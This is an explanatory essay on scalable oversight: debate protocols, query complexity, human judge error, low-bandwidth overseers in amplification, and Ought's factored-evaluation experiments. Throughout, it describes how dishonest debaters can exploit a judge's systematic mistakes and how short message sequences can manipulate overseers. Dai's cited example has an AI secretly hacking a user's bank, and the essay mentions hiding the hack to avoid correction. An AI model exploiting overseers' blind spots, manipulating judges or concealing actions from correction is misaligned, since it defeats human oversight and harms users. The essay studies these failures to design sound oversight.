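H answers a question about only one leaf per debate, but training may need many debates because the difference in payoff between honest and dishonest answers is small. A useful signal takes on the order of ρᵈ debates, which is 64 if ρ is 4 and the tree has three levels. In the binary tree with 20 levels, ρ is 2 if every claim needs both of its parts to be true, so training would take about a million debates. H would then answer roughly as many questions during training as the tree has leaves.

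### Debate query complexity

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure how much a verifier has to read. For a function f that takes n bits and returns 0 or 1, the debate query complexity, DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits that a verifier must inspect, in the input and the debaters' messages together, to decide every debate about f correctly. The messages can be much longer than this.

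For the binary tree, 21 bits are enough. Twenty record whether the debaters went left or right at each level, and the last is the value of the leaf they reached. A second method also works for calculations that take many steps in sequence. Alice writes down the result of every step, Bob gives the location of a wrong one, and the verifier reads that location, the result there and the two values it depends on. This takes log₂ s + 3 bits for a calculation with s steps, or about 23 for the tree.

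The main theorem is

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}.

PSPACE/poly extends PSPACE by allowing a polynomial amount of advice, which is extra information that depends only on the length of the input. By the theorem, this class contains exactly the problems for which the verifier needs to read a number of bits at most proportional to log n.

In one direction, the proof starts from an ordinary debate whose verifier runs in polynomial time. Alice writes out that verifier's calculation, Bob points to a mistake in it, and the new verifier checks only that step. In the other direction, a verifier that reads few bits can only ever look at a limited number of places, so the debaters can leave out any exchange it would never read, and a table of the verifier's possible moves can serve as the advice.

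Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of a million bits needs only about 20 queries, however complex the problem. Twenty is the minimum for any function that depends on all of its input. Their upper bound is higher for longer calculations but still small, at about 43 bits for a calculation with n² steps and 63 for one with n³.

These counts measure the bits the verifier reads, not the answers a human gives. A program could read the 20 bits that lead to the leaf, while H might need a week to supply the last one. The model also treats that last bit as part of a fixed input that the verifier reads without error, and it gives the debaters unlimited computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the count would change if the verifier also had to consult human judgment.

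### When one answer decides the debate

If the debate depends on one answer from H, a single systematic error can decide it. Suppose Alice's claim and all 1,048,576 leaf claims are true, but H would wrongly reject one in a million leaf claims. There is about a 65% chance that this tree contains at least one leaf H would reject. If Bob knows where it is, he can steer the debate there and win. Random errors at the same rate would matter far less, because Bob couldn't predict them, and H would have only a one-in-a-million chance of making one on the leaf he chose.

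Dishonest Alice has a different advantage. She builds the tree, so she can write an argument whose only false leaf is one that H will accept, such as a misreading of the "fleet provision" line. Giving H more time helps only if H uses it to find out what "fleet provision" means.

The theorems on doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate don't rule this out, because they define the correct result as whatever the procedure returns when it uses H's answers. If H always misreads the heading, "build the tram" is formally correct, so the honest debater wins by arguing for it and the city builds the wrong line.

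In prover-estimator debate, the possible rewards also grow at each level, so H's answer has the most influence. With ρ = 4 and three levels, Alice's initial reward is at most 1/256, while the comparison with H can change her payoff by up to 1. If Bob estimated the facts correctly, he would lose heavily whenever H got them wrong. Training would therefore push him to predict H's mistakes instead of correcting them.

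### Asking again and asking differently

Asking more people the same question reduces random error but not systematic error, such as the misreading of "fleet provision". Asking the same person again is even less useful, because someone who remembers their first answer will probably repeat it.

Rewording a question can help if the wording caused the error. A protocol that asked H whether the upkeep budget includes new vehicles could instead ask which line of the budget would pay for a new tram, or ask H to list everything that "fleet provision" covers. Suppose H gets each of three versions wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority answer is wrong 2.8% of the time. If half of each version's errors come from a shared cause that makes all three answers wrong together, the majority answer is wrong about 5.8% of the time.

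A question about different evidence is more likely to avoid the shared cause of error. For example, H could look for the vehicles in the purchasing contract without reading the upkeep budget. But somebody has to know that the contract exists and is relevant to the dispute. If the debaters choose the extra questions, a dishonest one may offer three that have the same flaw.

Once the debate has narrowed the dispute to one leaf, asking H three versions of the question adds only two questions. Asking three versions of every question in the full tree would add more than two million. Narrowing the dispute therefore makes more careful questioning practical, though no experiment has yet shown how often rewording exposes a systematic human error.

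Another approach is to spot-check H's answers in the robust procedures that Chen and colleagues study. If changing up to 1% of the answers can't affect the result, a model can only get a false result by misreporting more than 1% of them, and checking 300 answers at random would catch at least one misreported answer about 95% of the time. That number of checks is enough whether there are a million answers or a billion. The full method also has to ensure that the model reports the right questions.

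Spot checks don't need an opponent to find the lie, but they need hundreds of human answers where debate might need one. They also don't work for arguments that depend on every answer. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient single-model protocol can handle all such arguments, because the verifier might have to check each answer. Spot checks catch only the model's lies, not H's mistakes.

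### Checks that a person can get wrong

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* builds H's mistakes into the calculation. A model makes a claim, and a person carries out a series of checks on it. The claim is either true or false regardless of what the person thinks. Two numbers describe each check:

- q is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes when the person does the check correctly.
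- c is a lower limit on the chance that the person does it correctly.

A false claim therefore passes each check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q), even if every botched check counts as a pass. The protocol starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by this bound after each pass. It accepts the claim only if the score reaches 1/δ, and rejects it if a check fails or the allowed rounds run out first. The chance of accepting a false claim is then at most δ, whatever strategy the model uses.

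The paper's main example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. The organiser picks requirements at random, for example that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap, and checks the entries against fixed records. If only one of 100 requirements fails, a random check has a 1% chance of finding it, so q is 0.99. With c = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the schedule has to pass 332 checks.

Random checking is a poor choice here. Checking the whole list twice would take only 200 checks, and a single conflict would go undetected at most 1% of the time under the same assumption about c. Long reviews also make true claims more likely to be rejected, because any mistake by the organiser could lead to rejection. Even if the model answers every question properly, the theorem only guarantees that a correct schedule is accepted with probability at least 0.9³³², which is practically zero.

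The method does better when each check can expose an error anywhere in the claim. To test whether a matrix C is the product of A and B, a person can pick a random vector r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time. In a worked example, the targets are to accept a false product at most 5% of the time and reject a true one at most 10% of the time. Five such tests limit these error rates to 3.3% and 8.9%. A single full multiplication with the same total effort limits both to 6.2%, which misses the 5% target.

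Fewer questions are therefore not always better, even when H has more time for each. However, the example relies on assumed values for how mentally demanding people find each task. If full multiplication were half as demanding, it would also meet both targets.

Nobody has tested the protocol on people. The paper reports simulations in which one language model questioned another without prescribed checks or an evidence threshold. On 513 questions from a difficult test, Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 32% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's false initial answers without revision, but 25% of its true ones. When Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5, it accepted 37% of the false answers and 73% of the true ones. Surviving questioning is therefore weak evidence that an answer is true unless the questions have a known chance of exposing a mistake.

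The paper contrasts its approach, in which the human is the verifier, with doubly-efficient debate and the protocols of Chen and colleagues, in which an algorithm is the verifier and consults a human at certain steps. Human judgments define what is correct in those protocols, so if most readers misunderstand "fleet provision", the protocols accept their reading as the answer. The paper's approach counts that reading as an error.

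Human error can still break a protocol that accounts for it, because the limit c has to hold even when the model presents accurate evidence in a confusing way. A person who is right on 90% of ordinary checks but always misreads this heading doesn't satisfy c = 0.9. The guarantee fails in that case, and the designers may not know it.

The approach also requires each question to have a correct answer that doesn't depend on H's judgment. Whether the upkeep budget includes new vehicles has such an answer, but it is less clear that whether shorter waits are worth a longer journey to the hospital does, and the paper excludes such contested judgments. A protocol that treats H's judgment as the standard can still answer these questions, so its designers have to decide whose judgment to use.

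## Limiting what the human sees

A protocol that asks H only a few questions may still give H a long message to read, which gives a dishonest system more opportunity to mislead. Designers can limit how much any one person sees by showing each H a few words at a time and dividing the task among many people, or among copies of a model trained to imitate them.

### Two kinds of overseer

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), William Saunders distinguishes two kinds of human overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day for a task and can read as much of it as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer can receive only messages from a fixed, finite set. This limit applies to both the original question and the answers to the overseer's own subquestions. The overseer can still forward material without reading it.

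The limit protects H against attacks, which Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* describes as sequences of messages that make a person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Asking ten copies of H doesn't help, because the argument would persuade all ten. If copies can exchange long messages, one that has been persuaded can also pass the argument on to others.

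Christiano hopes that people can split any question into pieces that are simpler than the simplest attack. He measures a question's complexity by how unlikely H is to think of it. If H would produce Q with probability p(Q) when asked for a random question, Q's complexity is −log₂ p(Q) bits. He assumes that half the time H would answer this request by picking a random question and then choosing one of the N subquestions it leads to.

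A subquestion is then simpler than the question it came from if more than 2N equally likely questions could have led to it. With N = 16, this means more than 32 questions, so each split has to discard about 5 bits of information about the original. "Does the upkeep budget include new vehicles?" could come from hundreds of transport projects, so it reveals little about which city is asking or why. Christiano doesn't think this is the right definition of complexity and expects to find a better one.

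### Testing messages in advance

Christiano feels fairly safe with a set of 10⁸ possible messages and fairly unsafe with 10³⁰, but he doesn't know at what size between them attacks would start to appear. Saunders calculates that a set of 10⁸ allows messages of about ten words of typical English, or any two words from a vocabulary of 10,000. A set of 10³⁰ allows about 38 words of typical English.

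Testing H on 10⁸ messages at 30 seconds each would take about 830,000 hours, or 400 working years, which is expensive but possible. Christiano thinks testers would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often if they looked for likely ones instead of picking messages at random.

A complete test would stay valid after training, unlike an error rate measured on ordinary questions, because testers would already have tried every message a debater could pick. The test would show whether any message makes H stop cooperating, but testers would still need the correct answers to find H's honest mistakes.

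Making H this predictable limits which tasks low-bandwidth overseers can do. Saunders points out that designers could record H's reply to every possible message and replace H with a lookup table. If no combination of table lookups could do a task, these overseers can't do it either.

### One sentence, whole and in pieces

Suppose the transit office receives a French letter containing the sentence "Le directeur a posé un lapin au maire." A translator who reads the whole sentence recognises the idiom and writes "The director stood the mayor up."

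Now suppose each person can see only two words. One translates "a posé" as "put down", another translates "un lapin" as "a rabbit", and others translate the rest. The result is "The director put down a rabbit for the mayor." Each person translated their words reasonably, but nobody saw enough to notice that this was an odd thing for a transit director to do. A rule to check all nearby words against a dictionary of idioms would have caught the mistake, but somebody would have had to think of it beforehand.

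The restriction can also protect the translator from manipulation. If the letter goes on to urge its translator to alter the translation, someone who reads all of it might give in, while someone who sees only "un lapin" never reads the appeal.

### Knowledge that people can't put into words

Christiano accepts that translations would get worse. He writes that after enough splitting, the system might not know French at all and could only suggest consulting a dictionary. He proposes to split tasks anyway, leaving what he calls an "impoverished overseer" that can answer only the billion most common questions. He hopes many such overseers together could still solve hard problems by learning to use outside sources, including human experts.

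In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Wei Dai objects that the system would also lose much of its understanding of what people want. His concern is corrigibility, which he describes roughly as helping users and keeping them in control. To act this way, a person draws on a general sense of what people are like, forms a picture of the particular user, and weighs the request against that user's values. People can't fully explain how they do this, so they can't write it down as a series of small steps.

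Dai therefore expects the restricted overseer to take requests too literally. It would often miss ambiguities in a request, because noticing them takes a good command of the language. In the discussion, he gives the example of an AI that is asked to make some money and secretly hacks into the user's bank, because it doesn't know that the user would consider this wrong. A person who read the whole request would probably know that without being told, but a person who saw only the subquestion "Which of these methods earns the most?" could answer it correctly and still contribute to the theft.

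Dai doubts that outside sources would solve the problem. If the system has to learn language and human values from texts and experts, it's unclear why anyone would use restricted overseers rather than train an ordinary model on the same material. Consulting experts also brings back the original dilemma, because long questions could manipulate them and short ones would miss what they know but can't put into words. Christiano acknowledges that this trade-off remains, but hopes to keep it separate from the system's training.

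### Training people to notice ambiguity

Saunders replied that AI researchers could spend a long time studying how requests go wrong and then train H and H's assistants to look for signs of ambiguity. For the French letter, they might teach H to ask whether a common verb with an unexpected object forms an idiom. Saunders agreed that this seemed hard and might fail, and he wanted to see experiments.

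Dai answered that such thorough training would amount to giving people an algorithm to carry out by hand, as "human transistors". He asked why the researchers wouldn't simply program a computer. Christiano gave two reasons:

- The algorithm might be far too slow to run directly, whereas amplification could train a model to approximate it quickly.
- Even people who see very little can express much more than hand-written code.

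He considered the first reason more important. He also accepted that an explicit procedure might replace human judgment in this role, and gave that about a 50% chance if amplification works at all.

Christiano conceded more on ambiguity, agreeing that a small set of basic reasoning steps couldn't reliably detect it. He hoped the system would improve as amplification continued. He called Dai's post "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess about how amplification could work.

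Part of the dispute was about what "incorrigible" means. Christiano would call the bank hack a failure of competence, and would call the system incorrigible only if, for example, it hid the hack to avoid correction. Dai later added a note that he had used the term differently. The distinction matters for whether users can correct the system afterwards, but it doesn't reduce the number of misunderstandings. Christiano acknowledged that dangerous misunderstandings might become more common.

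Debate may recover some knowledge that people can't explain. Saunders quotes Christiano's account of a game in which two debaters argue about what an image shows. One says it shows a cat because of the pointed ears, then supports this with claims about lines and angles, until the dispute comes down to a single pixel that the judge can check. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily. But it's much less clear what a judge could similarly check in a dispute about whether a user would mind something.

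Saunders concluded that low-bandwidth oversight no longer teaches a model to reason as people do, because people first have to work out the reasoning explicitly, and this made him more nervous about the approach. In the discussion with Dai, he was unsure whether any middle setting would let people see enough to be competent but too little to be manipulated.

### Declining to answer

Designers could also let H reply that a question is not safe to answer. The defender of HCH who proposed the rulebook suggested this reply for political questions and for questions in decision theory, the study of rational choice. Decision theory questions can involve threats against H.

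A commenter objected that moral and social progress is inescapably political, and that if the system helps only with science and technology, people's capabilities could grow faster than their wisdom. The defender replied that people reason badly about politics, so a first system should stick to research they are good at, and more capable successors could help with politics later.

The commenter also asked what would happen if a rival or a possible partner confronted people with an urgent problem in decision theory. The defender found this more worrying, because researchers may need decision theory to finish making AI systems safe. He hoped they could avoid its most dangerous parts, but called his answer inadequate.

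Political questions may also be hard to separate from the rest. The tram example is an ordinary planning problem, but it includes a moral judgment about whether shorter waits are worth a longer journey to the hospital. If H declines 1% of leaf questions at random and each conclusion depends on 100 of them, about 63% of conclusions will be missing at least one answer.

Low-bandwidth oversight makes it harder for H to judge which questions to decline. Someone who sees only "Does the bus stop at the hospital?" can't tell whether it is part of a question about a timetable or about a political dispute. H may therefore answer part of a question that H would have declined after seeing all of it, or decline a harmless part because it mentions a sensitive subject.

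### Steering people with short messages

As in any HCH tree, short messages can still persuade H over several exchanges. Testing each message separately doesn't rule this out, because Christiano's definition of an attack covers whole sequences. If H reads four messages in a row, each from a set of 10⁸, there are 10³² possible sequences. Keeping the number of sequences at 10⁸ would require drawing each message from a set of only 100.

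Designers could instead have H start afresh after every message. This is easy if H is a trained model, but a real person will remember earlier messages. However, an H without memory can't notice that the last five messages all pushed in the same direction.

A group can also reach a harmful result even when nobody has been manipulated. Christiano gives the example of splitting a task into "What does the user want?" and "What behavior is best according to those values?" Suppose the first person answers that the mayor wants the tram finished on time. The second, asked how best to ensure this, suggests contracts that no future council can cancel. Both answers are reasonable, but together they take the decision away from the mayor and the voters.

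Christiano would rather ask what the office should do given its best guess about the mayor's wishes, which leaves room to check with the mayor. He thinks people who split questions need to understand which kinds of split cause this problem, because being sensible isn't enough. Researchers would first have to make progress on the theory.

The commenter on refusals also warned that a hostile AI outside the system could search for a message that looks harmless but leads the tree to write a manipulative question itself. The defender had assumed that no such adversary had access. A size limit offers some protection if it also applies to questions written inside the tree, because those questions would then have to come from the tested set.

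### Ought's experiment with film reviews

The research organisation Ought studied whether a group can do complex mental work if each person has very little context, an approach it calls factored cognition. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports one experiment. Someone who had read a whole film review, whom Ought calls an expert, wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim, true or false, with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument.

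Other participants each saw a single step, such as one subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. The table shows the results for three versions of each argument.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
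| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, in separate steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Accuracy in the last version was 69%, and rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time, so splitting the argument helped somewhat. But Ought chose the cutoffs for each version after seeing the data, and aimed to accept few false claims. With a different cutoff, accuracy in the last version fell to 59%. Even without this problem, 69% on 49 claims is consistent with a true accuracy of about 55% to 80%. The results also don't show whether the version with subclaims was better than the one with quotations alone.

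The judges' mistakes resemble those Dai predicted. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", meaning to insult them as immature adults. The details that made this clear were scattered across the review and wouldn't fit into a short quotation. In another case, the subclaims showed that a reviewer was glad a banned film had spread abroad, but not that the reason was its political message. Judges missed the gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations.

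Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and on average they leaned towards believing even most of the false ones. They also wrongly rejected some true claims. Of the 12 that Ought examined, six relied on indirect evidence, such as two paragraphs of description that no short quotation could convey.

Ought warns against applying the results broadly, because its own staff wrote the claims and chose ones that suited small trees. The experiment also has no group of ordinary participants who read the whole review, so it doesn't measure how much the restriction reduced accuracy. Ought expected larger trees and rebuttals in the expert's own words to improve the results.

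An informal programming relay had more mixed results. Each participant worked on a problem for ten minutes and left notes for the next person. One participant thought a fast test for prime numbers was a good step to hand over, because someone could write it in ten minutes without understanding the whole problem. But some later participants spent their turns tidying the notes, and some problems seemed too big for anyone to grasp in ten minutes.

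It isn't clear how far Ought took this work. Dai later commented on a post by Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, to ask whether it was the final update, and nobody answered there. Someone also asked Ought's chief operating officer, who posts as jungofthewon, whether anyone was still researching factored cognition apart from its use in Elicit, Ought's research tool, and got the reply "Outside of Elicit, not sure."

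### Which failures the limit affects

Low-bandwidth oversight should reduce deliberate departures from the assigned question, because a person who sees only two words of a task can't tell that a particular answer would prevent a disaster. But it also makes accidental misreadings more likely, because nobody can compare an answer with the whole request.

Limiting what each person sees also produces many more trivial questions. A 300-word letter that one translator could read in two minutes becomes at least 150 questions at two words each, not counting the work of combining the answers. People who answer them all will probably get bored and careless. A model or a lookup table won't get bored, but it will lack the knowledge that people could use only when they saw the whole letter. Parts that stay as hard as the original question may become impossible to answer.

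The effect on judge hacking is mixed. A lookup table gives the same reply every time, so all its errors are systematic. But designers who find an error can correct it everywhere by changing one entry, and a debater can't invent a message that the table doesn't contain. Debaters would have more to gain by hiding a flaw in how the pieces fit together, like the gap that Ought's judges missed in the argument about the banned film.
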